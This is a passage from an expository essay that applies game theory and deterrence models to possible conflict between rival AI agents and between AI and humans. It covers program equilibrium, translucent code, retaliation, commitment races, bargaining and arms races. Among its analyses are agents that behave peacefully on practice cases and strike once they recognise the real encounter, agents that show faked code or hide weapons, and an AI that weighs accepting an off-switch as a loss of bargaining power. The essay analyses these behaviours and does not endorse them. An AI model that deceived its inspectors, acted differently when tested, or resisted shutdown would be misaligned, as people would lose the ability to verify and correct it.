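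Programs that simulate can also cooperate with programs that look for proofs. Löb's theorem can be used to show this for a FairBot that meets Oesterheld's program. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program always holds back, FairBot finds it and holds back. Oesterheld's program then holds back too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if it is provable that Oesterheld's program always holds back, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

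### Peace is only one of the equilibria

Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a game has a very wide range of equilibria. His theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the players can produce by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like. Some program equilibrium produces such a pair if and only if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other does. At s = 0.95, that minimum is 4.95, which an agent can always get by striking.

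Mutual restraint satisfies this condition, but so does mutual attack. If B's program ignores A's code and always strikes, A can do no better than to strike too. Outcomes that are terrible for one side can also satisfy it. Suppose A submits a program that strikes 53 per cent of the time and B submits one that never strikes, except that each program always strikes if the other side has submitted a different one. A gets 10.2 and B gets just under 5. B has about an even chance of being destroyed, but it would do slightly worse by submitting any other program.

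The ability to read code therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem like the stag hunt, in which the agents must settle on the same good equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives some reason to think they can. It reports simulations in which the more successful programs in a population became more common. Every population of eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of those with ten. A and B meet only once and have no such history, but their developers might have copied programs that did well in earlier encounters. The results also depend on which programs the researchers included.

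Tennenholtz's model leaves out the time that computation takes. He allowed only programs without loops, so every program was certain to finish. Fortnow (2009), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but reduces its payoff the longer it runs, and still finds a very wide range of equilibria.

### When agents learn, or see only part of each other

Modern AI systems learn by adjusting many numbers, called parameters, so they don't look much like FairBot. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) gives each agent a single parameter. Raising it makes both the agent and its rival more likely to hold back, though by different amounts. The quantity γ measures how strongly an agent responds to its rival's parameter compared with its own. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its own parameter in whatever direction raises its payoff.

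If both start near even odds of striking, they move towards restraint only when

γ > (T + P − R − V) / (R + T − P − V),

where R is the payoff from mutual restraint, P from mutual attack, T from an unanswered strike, and V from being the victim of one. At s = 0.95, γ must be above 0.32, so an agent has to respond to its rival's parameter about a third as strongly as to its own. At s = 0.8, 0.12 is enough.

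The model doesn't explain where this response would come from. Todorov and colleagues also tested small neural networks that had to learn how strongly to respond to their rivals. Those that began with a strong response learned to cooperate, but those that began with none did not reliably learn to. All the agents had full access to their rivals' parameters.

Real agents would probably not see each other's code in full. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives each program only a signal about which of eight programs it faces. A program refrains from attacking if the signal makes it confident enough that it would want to cooperate with its rival. When the required confidence is 80 per cent, every equilibrium is mutual attack if the signal removes 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the rival's identity. At 48 per cent, a fully peaceful equilibrium appears,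 and every simulated population reaches it. If programs need only 50 per cent confidence, removing 14 per cent of the uncertainty is enough. If they need to be certain, the signal must remove all of it. Agents that could be destroyed have good reason to require high confidence, so they may need to know a great deal about each other before they cooperate.

The same paper proves that transparency does not help if each agent can change what its program does without changing what its rival observes. The equilibria in which neither agent randomises then have the same outcomes as in the original game, so at s = 0.95 both agents strike. For example, if A can only test B's program on practice cases, B can hold back in all of them and strike when it recognises the real encounter. Oesterheld's program has the same weakness if its rival can tell a simulation from reality.

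### Would it work with weapons?

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". They think the most artificial part of their model is that agents exchange code with perfect reliability, followed by the long computations that the proofs might need.

A could show B the code of a FairBot while running something else, so B would have to examine the machine that controls A's weapons, not just a file that A sends. The examination doesn't have to be perfect. As with the translucent players in the previous section, if A otherwise trusts B and s = 0.95, a 7.34 per cent chance that B will discover a fake and strike too is enough to deter A from showing one. If destroying the rival added 6.7 instead of 2, as in the variation based on Salib and Goldstein's table, the chance would have to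 be above 63 per cent.

Hidden weapons are harder to deal with, because B could show A its genuine code and still attack. For example, B could keep a second copy of itself on a disconnected machine, with orders to attack an hour later. A FairBot can prove what one program will do, but A needs to know what everything under B's control will do. If both agents can hide weapons, each can change its real move without changing what the other sees, so they are back in the original prisoner's dilemma. To avoid this, A would need to search B's territory as well as its code, and it could never be sure that it had found everything.

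Showing code may also help a rival attack, because code that reveals how an agent decides can reveal its security flaws too, which raises s. Suppose that A and B meet at s = 0.5, where restraint is dominant and neither needs to trust the other. If exchanging code raised s to 0.95, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would depend on the exchange to keep the peace. If one agent showed its code first, its rival would gain a better first strike without revealing its own code. Omohundro's "Mutually Assured Distraction" took the opposite approach and relied on each side being too complicated for its competitors to model.

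Without showing all its code, an agent might still be able to prove that it won't attack. Todorov and colleagues suggest that future work should study agents that reveal only certified facts about themselves. The other agent would still need to trust whoever or whatever did the certifying, and a certificate about the code wouldn't cover hidden weapons.

A program needs a default move for when it can't analyse its rival. FairBot strikes if it finds no proof, so it would attack any rival too complicated to analyse, including a peaceful neural network. At s = 0.95, striking is the better reply to an agent whose move doesn't depend on one's own. But at s = 0.8, holding back is better against an unreadable rival if the agent thinks the chance of being attacked is below 33 per cent. FairBot could then start a war that leaves both sides worse off because its search ran out of time.

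Reading code also takes time. In Tennenholtz's game, neither player can strike until both programs have finished reading, but nothing enforces this rule between A and B. If A uses Oesterheld's program with an ε of 5 per cent, it must run 19 simulations on average before it acts, and some of these simulate an agent that may be as complex as A. A does not attack while it reads, so at s = 0.95 B gets 10.4 by destroying it before it finishes. B can reason that A might do the same. They therefore face the original problem before either has read any code, unless something else makes it safe to wait, such as weapons that would survive a first strike or a delay before any attack could land.

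## Can threats and commitments keep the peace?

An agent whose weapons would survive a first strike does not have to strike first, but those weapons protect it only if its rival expects it to use them. *Deterrence* is the use of a threat to stop someone from acting, and the standard example is a promise to retaliate against any attack. *Compellence*, a word Schelling coined in the 1960s, is the use of a threat to make someone act, for instance to withdraw troops or hand over territory. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give way openly, whereas a state that gives way to a deterrent threat only has to keep doing nothing and can claim that it never meant to attack.

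### Would the victim retaliate?

So far, the illustrative model has assumed that the victim of a failed strike always retaliates, even though the victim's payoff is 10 either way. If retaliating reduced that payoff at all, the victim would do better to leave the attacker alone, since revenge doesn't undo the attack and the two will never meet again. The victim might still retaliate to prevent another attack or to take the attacker's resources. But if B can foresee that A would gain nothing by retaliating, B has little reason to fear A's weapons.

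A threat is *credible* if its maker would carry it out, or is bound to, when the time comes. Suppose A's threat has no credibility at all, because B knows that A would never retaliate. If B strikes and succeeds, it has 11, as before. If it fails, it keeps its 10 less the 1 it paid for the strike. Its average payoff is

11s + 9(1 − s) = 9 + 2s,

which is more than the 10 it gets from peace whenever s is above 0.5. If A is certain to retaliate, a failed strike leaves B with −1 instead of 9, which gives the earlier threshold of about 0.917.

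Between these extremes, let r be the probability that A retaliates after a failed strike. B expects

11s + (1 − s)(9 − 10r).

At s = 0.8 this comes to 10.6 − 2r, so a 30 per cent chance of retaliation removes B's gain. The chance needed is 5 per cent at s = 0.6, 13 per cent at 0.7 and 80 per cent at 0.9. Even a threat that probably won't be carried out can therefore deter a greedy rival, unless nearly every first strike succeeds. A rival that fears attack is harder to deter. At s = 0.8, even certain retaliation would not stop B if it thought A was more than 33 per cent likely to strike.

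### Making retaliation believable

One remedy is to automate retaliation, so that the victim has no decision to make. A program that launches whenever its sensors detect an attack will retaliate even when doing so is pointless. An AI agent might commit itself this way more easily than a government could, by rewriting its own code to ignore the downsides of retaliating.

Sensors can give false alarms, though, and B can tolerate no more risk of a launch caused by one than of any other attack. At s = 0.9, that limit is only about 5 per cent. A needs its retaliation to be nearly certain when most first strikes succeed, but that is also when B has the most to fear from A's mistakes.

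Schelling proposed another remedy, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. A government that threatens certain mutual destruction over a small dispute is hard to believe, because it would have to choose to destroy itself. It can more plausibly take a step that might get out of control, such as putting its forces on alert.

Suppose A wants a resource worth 2 that B holds, and starts a crisis that could destroy them both. B has 10 with the resource and 8 without it, so it will hold out while the risk of destruction is below 20 per cent. A has 10 now and would have 12 if it won, so it will press on only while the risk is below about 17 per cent. A therefore backs down first. In this example, the side defending what it already has can tolerate more risk, which is one reason to expect deterrence to be easier than compellence.

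The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of such crises, in which the two sides raise the risk in stages until one gives way. A and B each choose only once, so they cannot raise the risk in stages. Only a risk they have fixed in advance, such as a 30 per cent chance of retaliation, can deter either from attacking.

Reputation often gives states a reason to retaliate. Letting one attack pass may invite others, so a government hits back to protect itself in later disputes. A one-shot game with no audience has no later disputes, so this reason doesn't apply.

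### Threats the rival doesn't know about

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet announced it. The threat is credible but deters nobody, because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects.

The r in the formula above is therefore B's estimate, which may be wrong. If A has bound itself to retaliate but B thinks the chance of retaliation is only 20 per cent, B expects 10.2 from striking at s = 0.8, so it attacks. If A is only bluffing but B puts the chance at 40 per cent, B expects 9.8 and holds back, which leaves A better off than a commitment that B doesn't know about.

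A and B exchange no messages, so B must either observe A's commitment or infer it. B might read A's code, with the difficulties described in the previous section. It might also reason that many agents in A's position would have made their retaliation automatic. If B thinks that more than 30 per cent of them have done so, and cannot tell which, it attacks none of them. Agents that haven't committed are then protected too, so each agent has a reason to save the resources that committing takes. But if too many agents don't commit, rivals will stop expecting retaliation.

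### Why not make a deal?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most accounts of war don't explain why the two sides fail to settle their dispute by bargaining. Fighting always causes losses, so both sides would be better off if they agreed in advance to whatever the war would have decided. In his view, an explanation has to show what prevents them from finding a settlement or keeping it, and the lack of a world government to stop them from fighting isn't enough.

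The philosopher Simon Goldstein, co-author of the proposal on AI rights, applies this bargaining model to a possible war between AI systems and humans. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resource. War is then worth half of 80, or 40, to each side. Both would rather accept any division that gives each of them more than 40 than fight, so A's share can be anything between 40 and 60. If A had only a 30 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 24 to A and 56 to B, and A's share could be anything between 24 and 44. In both cases the range is 20 wide, which is the amount that war would destroy.

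The range of acceptable deals can disappear if the sides disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance and B thinks the chances are even, A wants at least 64 and B at least 40, which together is more than there is to share. With these losses, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent.

They could try to correct each other's mistakes, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose A must make B one final offer, and doesn't know whether B is strong, with a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 per cent chance. An offer of 56 satisfies B either way and leaves A with 44. An offer of 24 satisfies only a weak B, so A gets 76 if B is weak and a war worth 24 to A if B is strong. If A thinks the two are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 to A on average, which is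 more than 44, so A makes it and accepts a 50 per cent chance of war. A strong B can't prevent this by declaring its strength, because a weak B would say the same.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such disagreements would be especially likely between humans and AI systems. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of winning a war, and the two sides have never fought. Humans might also assume that AI systems could never be more than obedient tools. If humans were certain of victory, they would insist on at least 80, and an AI would fight if it thought its chance of winning was better than 25 per cent. Two AI agents would also have no record of past wars, but they might estimate each other's strength better if they had similar designs.

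Agents that agree about everything may still be unable to keep a deal. At s = 0.95 in the illustrative model, an agent that has an amount y in peacetime expects 0.95y + 0.9 from striking a restrained rival, so it would keep the peace only if y were at least 18. Both agents would need that much, but they have only 20 between them, so no division makes peace safe if either can strike after signing. At s = 0.9, each needs only 8, and a deal is possible. Deals become impossible when s rises above 11/12, which is where the prisoner's dilemma begins.

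A change in relative strength can also make a deal impossible to keep. A rising power may promise to treat its rival generously, but it will have little reason to do so once it is stronger. The rival may therefore attack while it still has the advantage. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way. Goldstein expects such shifts in AI, because new abilities may appear suddenly and AI systems may help improve themselves. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would lose much of its power to resist later human demands.

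### Testing the bargaining model with people

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the argument about rising powers with 470 students in Nanjing. A rising player and a declining player divided 10 tokens in each of two stages. At each stage the rising player made an offer, which the declining player could accept or reject by fighting. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight at the first stage and a 30 per cent chance at the second.

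Fighting at the first stage was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, but the rising player could hand over at most 10 at that stage. The rising player could promise more later, but it would have no reason to keep that promise, because by then a fight would be worth only 1 token to the declining player. Theory therefore predicts that the declining player fights at the first stage. Abbink and colleagues compared this basic game with six variations.

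| Version of the game | Prediction | Fights at the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first chance is 70%, not 80% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | War | 28.9% |
| Same pair plays all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| A fight costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| A fight costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

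Binding promises made war less common, as the theory implies, but they were far from ending it. One reason is that 42 per cent of the binding offers were worth less than the declining player could expect from fighting. But declining players also rejected 32 per cent of the offers that were high enough.

Nonbinding conversation reduced fighting more than binding promises did. Players often agreed to split the total equally, so talking may have helped them settle on a fair division. In the basic game, war was worth 11 tokens on average, so a cautious player also had good reason to accept a certain 10.

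The rising player in this experiment could not attack, so fear of being struck first could not have caused any of the fighting. The players also risked a few yuan rather than their survival, as Abbink and colleagues acknowledge. The results support the view that fighting is more likely when power shifts and when war causes small losses, but they provide little evidence about how often two agents in mortal danger would fight.

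### Extortion and the race to commit

An agent that can bind itself to retaliate can also bind itself to attack unless its rival pays. Suppose that at s = 0.8 the agents can communicate, and A threatens to attack unless B gives it 3. Attacking a restrained rival would leave A worse off than peace, so the threat is a bluff if A can still change its mind. But if B can see that A has bound itself to carry out the threat, B gets 7 by paying and 4.8 by fighting, so it does better to pay, which leaves A with 13.

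If B refuses anyway, both fight and A gets 4.8 too. The threat is therefore worth making only if A thinks B is more than 63 per cent likely to give in. B can protect itself by committing never to give in, as long as A learns of this before making its own commitment. So each agent has a reason to commit first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher, described the danger of rushing to commit in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*. An agent that sees the advantage of committing first may do so before it has thought carefully about its rival. It may even avoid learning what its rival has done, because finding out that the rival has already committed would give it a reason to give in. If both agents commit in haste, they may be bound to fight.

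Schelling gave an example in which two people haggle by post. Each writes a final price in a letter and is bound to it as soon as he signs. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible prices and lose a sale that both wanted.

Baliga and Sjöström analyse a military version. Suppose each side holds half of a resource worth 100, and war would give each an even chance of winning all of it but do each side 20 worth of damage. War is then worth 30 to each side on average. Either side can try to bind itself to demanding more, perhaps by occupying territory, and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. If only one side succeeds, it can demand 70, because the other would expect no more than 30 from fighting. If both succeed, they go to war.

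Trying to commit raises a side's average payoff by 10 if the other side does nothing and by 5 if the other side also tries. If the attempt itself takes less than 5 off a side's payoff, each side does better by trying, whatever the other does. Both sides then try, war breaks out a quarter of the time, and each side averages 45, minus what the attempt takes off, instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried. The decision to try is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither side wants a war.

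A more destructive war can make this problem worse. Suppose trying to commit costs 7. If war costs each side 20, there is an equilibrium in which only one side tries to commit and war never happens. If war costs each side 40, it is worth only 10 to each, so a side that commits alone can demand 90. This doubles the gain from trying, so both sides try, and war breaks out a quarter of the time.

In the Nanjing experiment, by contrast, players fought less when fights were more costly. The difference is that players in the experiment chose whether to fight after seeing the offer, while in Baliga and Sjöström's model war is an accident that follows two attempts to gain an advantage. Their example is the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to support their claims. According to the historian they cite, neither government wanted a war, but their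 forces clashed and neither side could back down.

### Making commitments safer

A conditional commitment can protect an agent without threatening a peaceful rival. For example, A could commit to making no demands and rejecting any demand from B. If B did the same, both would get 10. The programs in the previous section show that two such commitments can depend on each other without looping forever.

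But the agents may disagree about what is fair. One might regard a payment of 3 as compensation for some past harm, while the other regards it as extortion. If each is bound to reject anything it thinks unfair, they may fight. In a 2013 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested rejecting an unfair demand only often enough to make it unprofitable. In the example above, B would need to refuse A's demand for 3 a little more than 37 per cent of the time. A would then do better to make no demand. If A made one anyway because it honestly disagreed about fairness, the agents would still avoid war more than 60 per cent of the time.

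*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers people who send representatives, such as AI agents, to bargain for them. The people can change their representatives' instructions before the bargaining. A change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it is certain to leave everyone at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives bargain.

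Suppose that a failure to agree would lead to a war worth 4.8 to each side. The two sides could tell their representatives to bargain as they otherwise would, but to replace any war with a limited conflict worth 7 to each side. The representatives would fail to agree just as often, but each failure would do less harm. Both sides can tell that they would gain without knowing how often failures occur.

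The representatives must behave as if failure still meant war, which is difficult to ensure. If they take more risks because failure is now less harmful, the change may make things worse. Each side must also be able to check the other's instructions, and the sides may disagree about which of several improvements to adopt. An agent that wants its rival permanently gone may not accept a limited conflict.

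*When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) asks whether advanced AI systems would overcome the obstacles in Fearon's model. Such systems might be better than states at proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. But an agent with these abilities may still prefer to hide information, or may already have made an incompatible commitment. Some agents might also want things that conflict gives them, so a war that is terrible for humans may not be bad for the agents.

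### Showing that one will not attack

An agent can also try to prevent an attack by reassuring its rival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other states if it were about to develop AI powerful enough to overwhelm them. Those states might otherwise attack while they still could.

Their model compares a restrained state with an aggressive one that would use its advantage to crush its rivals. If a gesture sets a state back equally whatever it does later, rivals cannot use it to tell the two apart. An aggressive state would make the gesture too, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. The sacrifices that Kydd recommends therefore don't work in this model.

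A penalty that falls only on a state that attacks works better, but it must be at least as large as the gain from attacking. In the illustrative model at s = 0.95, that gain is 0.4, so an agent could reassure a peaceful rival by leaving a deposit of a little over 0.4 with a third party, to be forfeited if the agent attacked. If destroying the rival added 6.7 instead of 2, the deposit would have to be about 5, or half of everything the agent has. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in another country, where their owner could use them remotely but would lose them if it broke its promise. They warn that a sufficiently powerful attacker might seize its deposit back, and that powerful AI might make a state so rich that losing even a sum that is vast by today's standards would seem trivial.

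The rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it would lose 5 by attacking now and 10 by being crushed later. It will wait if it thinks the chance of being crushed is below 50 per cent. If it thinks the other side has a 70 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 60 per cent chance of then using it to crush the rival, the overall risk is 42 per cent and the rival will wait. When the risk is only slightly above 50 per cent, a modest signal of peaceful intentions can be enough to prevent an attack. But the signal may lose its value later, because new leaders may take over or power may change the old ones.

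Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an attack, which the engineer Eric Drexler called "active shields". An agent with such weapons could retaliate without threatening a first strike, but only if they made up most of its arsenal and its rival was sure that it had no hidden weapons. The weapons would also need to recognise an attack even when one side was trying to deceive them. Patell and Guest think a simpler restriction might be easier to enforce, such as a device that disables a missile if it enters a particular country's airspace.

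A model in Baliga and Sjöström's survey shows how much such a restriction could achieve. In the model, only a side that has visibly mobilised can attack, so a side that hasn't mobilised is visibly harmless for now. The model can be applied to the population in which 1 agent in 42 is aggressive and fear leads every agent to strike at s = 0.8. If each agent could first give up its ability to strike, in full view of its rival, while keeping its ability to retaliate, only about 1 agent in 20 would refuse, and the chance of peace would rise from zero to about 95 per cent. An agent that gave up its ability to strike would risk being attacked by the few aggressors, but it would no longer frighten anyone else into attacking.

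At s = 0.95 the same step would fail. If an agent could only retaliate, its rival would have no reason to fear a first strike, but the rival would still get 10.4 by attacking and only 10 by leaving the agent alone.

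## What does it cost to remain able to retaliate?

An agent that wants its weapons to survive a first strike must maintain, hide and guard them, and replace whatever wears out, for as long as its rival exists. The weapons may also cause an accidental war, and a rival that notices them may build more of its own. The upkeep also gives the agent a reason to attack, because destroying the rival would end the need for it.

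### When upkeep makes an attack worthwhile

The illustrative model has so far included no cost for staying able to retaliate. Let *upkeep*, m, be everything an agent will have to spend on its deterrent from now on while the rival exists, measured on the same scale as the model's payoffs. Money already spent on weapons doesn't count, because destroying the rival would not recover that money.

Suppose upkeep stops once the rival is gone. Peace is then worth 10 − m to each agent. The other payoffs don't change, because every attack in the model leaves only one survivor. Striking a restrained rival still yields 12s − 1 on average, so it is better than peace when

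12s − 1 > 10 − m, which means m > 11 − 12s.

| First-strike success (s) | Upkeep above which striking a restrained rival pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 8.6 |

The effect of the spending therefore matters as much as the amount. Suppose both agents spend 3 on hiding their weapons. If s stays at 0.8, each gets 7 from peace and 8.6 from striking a restrained rival, so the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma. If the spending lowers s to 0.5, a strike yields only 5, and restraint is dominant.

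When A spends to protect itself, B has less reason to strike because the strike is less likely to succeed. But A's own temptation to strike depends on what B has spent. If A spent 3 and B spent nothing, A would still have an 80 per cent chance of destroying B, and would gain 1.6 by trying.

Even upkeep below the threshold also makes agents less tolerant of risk. At s = 0.8, an agent can tolerate a 33 per cent chance of attack without upkeep, 24 per cent when upkeep is 0.5, and 12.5 per cent when it is 1.

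However, a victor may have to continue the upkeep to guard against other rivals. At s = 0.8, if half the upkeep continued after a victory, an attack would be worthwhile only when m was above about 2.3. If all of it continued, m would have to be above 7.

### Guns, butter and costly peace

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, modeled two states that repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and decide in each period whether to attack. He found conditions under which neither ever attacks. In his 2006 article on commitment problems, Powell used the same model to show how the military spending that keeps the peace can become a reason for war.

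Let the two states' combined resources be 1 in each period. They spend m₁ and m₂ of this on defence, and a war would permanently destroy a fraction d. The winner would take everything that was left and would no longer need an army. If both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)Δ.

Here Δ is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it prepares for war and attacks first, and its chance if its rival does. Suppose each state spends 10 per cent of their combined resources on defence. If Δ is zero, so that attacking first brings no advantage, at least one state prefers war when war would destroy less than 20 per cent of those resources. If Δ is 0.1, the limit rises to about 27 per cent.

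Powell's example is President Eisenhower's 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he feared that the expense, if it continued indefinitely, would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He never ordered an attack on the Soviet Union, so the letter is evidence that a leader considered this argument, but not that it has caused a war.

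American defence spending in 1953, the last year of the Korean War, was about 14 per cent of national output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world figure at 2.5 per cent in 2024. If the 10 in the illustrative model stood for income, these shares would make the upkeep, m, about 1.4 and 0.25. With an upkeep of 0.25, attack is worthwhile only when s is above about 0.9. The comparison is rough, because the 10 also includes survival and everything else an agent values.

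Coe (2012) argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that the expense of peace caused the Iraq War of 2003. After the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States and its allies tried to contain Iraq through economic sanctions, limits on oil sales, forces at nearby bases and patrols over the north and south of the country. Coe thinks the United States attacked once it expected containment to cost more than war, an explanation he calls "costly peace". It depends on what leaders expected, and they could be badly wrong, as American officials were about how long the fighting would last.

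Coe also concludes that some wars leave both sides better off on average than the peace they replace, so outsiders who prevent such a war may do harm. In the illustrative model at s = 0.8, an unanswered strike is worth 8.6 to the attacker and 2 to the victim, or 10.6 together, while peace is worth 20 − 2m to the pair. War is better for the pair only when upkeep, m, is above 4.7, but a side does better by attacking once upkeep is above 1.4. Between those two levels, the attacker gains less than the victim loses.

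Both agents would do even better if they could trust each other without weapons and keep 10 each. Coe accepts that costly peace, like war, arises because the two sides cannot bind themselves to an agreement or do not know enough about each other.

### How much would rivals arm?

Upkeep in the illustrative model is a fixed number, but agents would choose how much to spend, partly in response to each other. In Fearon (2011), *Arming and Arms Races*, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. Weapons last, so arsenals grow. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds only if the attacker has a certain multiple of the defender's arms. If the states are equally matched, patient enough, and value conquest enough, they keep building until neither could reach that multiple by building one more unit while the other built nothing.

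| Multiple needed for a successful attack | Units each state builds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |

For example, if an attacker needs twice as many arms as the defender to succeed, one unit each is not enough to deter an attack, because a state that built a second would have double its rival's force. Two units each are enough, because a third would give an advantage of only three to two. If equal forces were enough for a successful attack, the states would keep building arms forever.

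The arsenals also have to be larger if a state can build more weapons before its rival responds. An AI agent that could multiply its forces by copying software might grow much stronger between two inspections, so its rival would need a large margin of safety.

In a second version of Fearon's model, extra arms make victory more likely but not certain. The states may then fight at once because they foresee that an arms race would be too expensive. Immediate war is more likely when military technology favours attack and when the states place a high value on conquest.

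In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2009), Jackson and Morelli assume that two countries have to buy their forces again in each period, as they do when they pay soldiers. The countries choose their spending at the same time, see what the other has bought, and then decide whether to attack.

In one of the paper's examples, each country values the next period's consumption half as much as this period's. A country's chance of winning a war is its share of all the arms, and the winner gains half of the loser's future resources. If war costs each side at least half a period's resources, there is an equilibrium in which neither country arms or attacks. If war costs each side less than an eighth of a period's resources, there is an equilibrium in which both spend 37.5 per cent of their resources on arms and fight at once, because war is cheaper than continuing to pay for an army.

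Between these limits, no predictable level of arms can last. If both countries were heavily armed and at peace, each could save money by arming slightly less, since its rival would not start an expensive war for a slight advantage. But if both had small armies, either could gain by arming heavily and attacking. So in equilibrium, each country chooses its spending at random, and every period brings some risk of war.

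In Jackson and Morelli's model, a country sometimes spends little on arms and risks attack ("dove"), sometimes spends heavily and attacks a weak rival ("hawk"), and sometimes chooses a middle level that would be wasteful against a weak rival but deters a strong one ("deterrent"). In a simplified version with only three possible levels, giving hawks a better chance of defeating doves makes peace more likely, because countries respond by choosing the deterrent level more often.

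Leaders who don't choose at random are still unpredictable in this sense if a rival cannot observe the considerations that determine their spending. Jackson and Morelli attribute the difference between their results and Powell's to timing. Countries in Powell's model take turns choosing their forces, so each knows that the other will see its choice and can respond before its own next turn. Two agents that could arm secretly or at the last moment would be closer to the countries in Jackson and Morelli's model.

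### When weapons provoke an attack

More weapons make war more destructive, which should discourage attack. In the model in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), weapons always help to keep the peace if both sides have the same information. If the two sides have different information, a larger stock of weapons can make peace easier or harder to maintain.

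Chassang and Padro i Miquel explain this by separating the preemptive motive for attack, which is fear, from the *predatory* motive, which is the hope of gaining from a rival that holds back. Their game is repeated, so players can respond to an attack in later rounds. A and B cannot, but both motives also exist in a single encounter, as some invented payoffs show.

| Arsenals | Striking a restrained rival | Both strike | Holding back when struck | Tolerable chance of attack |
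|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before, at s = 0.8 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 2 | 33% |
| Larger | 8 | 4.6 | 0 | 30% |
| Very large | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 67% |

Peace is worth 10 in every row. Larger arsenals reduce the predatory motive, because attacking a peaceful rival loses 2 instead of 1.4. But they also increase the harm to an agent caught unprepared, and this effect is slightly stronger. Very large arsenals make an attack so damaging for the attacker that each agent can tolerate much more suspicion.

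Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace. In the illustrative model, suppose A's first strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time and B's only 20 per cent. B then does better by holding back, whatever A does. A can work this out, so it doesn't fear an attack and gets 10 from peace instead of 7.4 from striking. If both had a 70 per cent chance of success, peace would require some trust.

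A show of strength may also make a rival back down. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) models two cautious players, each of which can challenge the other for territory. If war does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, aggression by one player makes the other more aggressive. Otherwise, it makes the other more likely to give way. Weapons that can survive a first strike reduce the advantage of moving first, so they should be less provocative than weapons designed to destroy a rival's forces.

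### Accidents and false alarms

A deterrent can fail even if nobody wants to attack. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such, a human check that a program launching automatically would not have had.

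These incidents prove that false alarms happen, but neither led to a launch, so they do not reveal how often a false alarm would start a war. Even a small risk adds up if it continues. If the chance of an accidental war is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one such war in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

A 1 per cent annual risk of war adds up to a chance of about 63 per cent over a century. At 0.1 per cent a year, reaching the same figure would take about a thousand years. If two agents each had a separate 1 per cent annual risk of causing a war, the chance over a century would be 87 per cent. The total stays low only if the annual risk keeps falling. A risk that began at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each year would add up to no more than 10 per cent, however long the agents coexisted.

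Accident risk can encourage deliberate attack in the same way that upkeep does. Suppose an accident would destroy both agents, and the danger ends when one of them is gone. At s = 0.8, striking a restrained rival is worth 8.6, and peace is worth less than that once the total chance of an accident is above 14 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the total passes 14 per cent in the sixteenth year. An agent that expects to live for centuries might therefore decide that an early attack is safer than a long peace in which both sides keep unreliable weapons.

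A risk of accidental escalation may also deter attacks. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* (2025) models conventional wars that could accidentally become nuclear, and finds that this danger can increase or reduce the conventional forces a state needs for deterrence. The danger makes war worse for everyone, which gives an attacker a reason to be cautious but may also make a defender less willing to fight back.

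### Cheaper ways to survive

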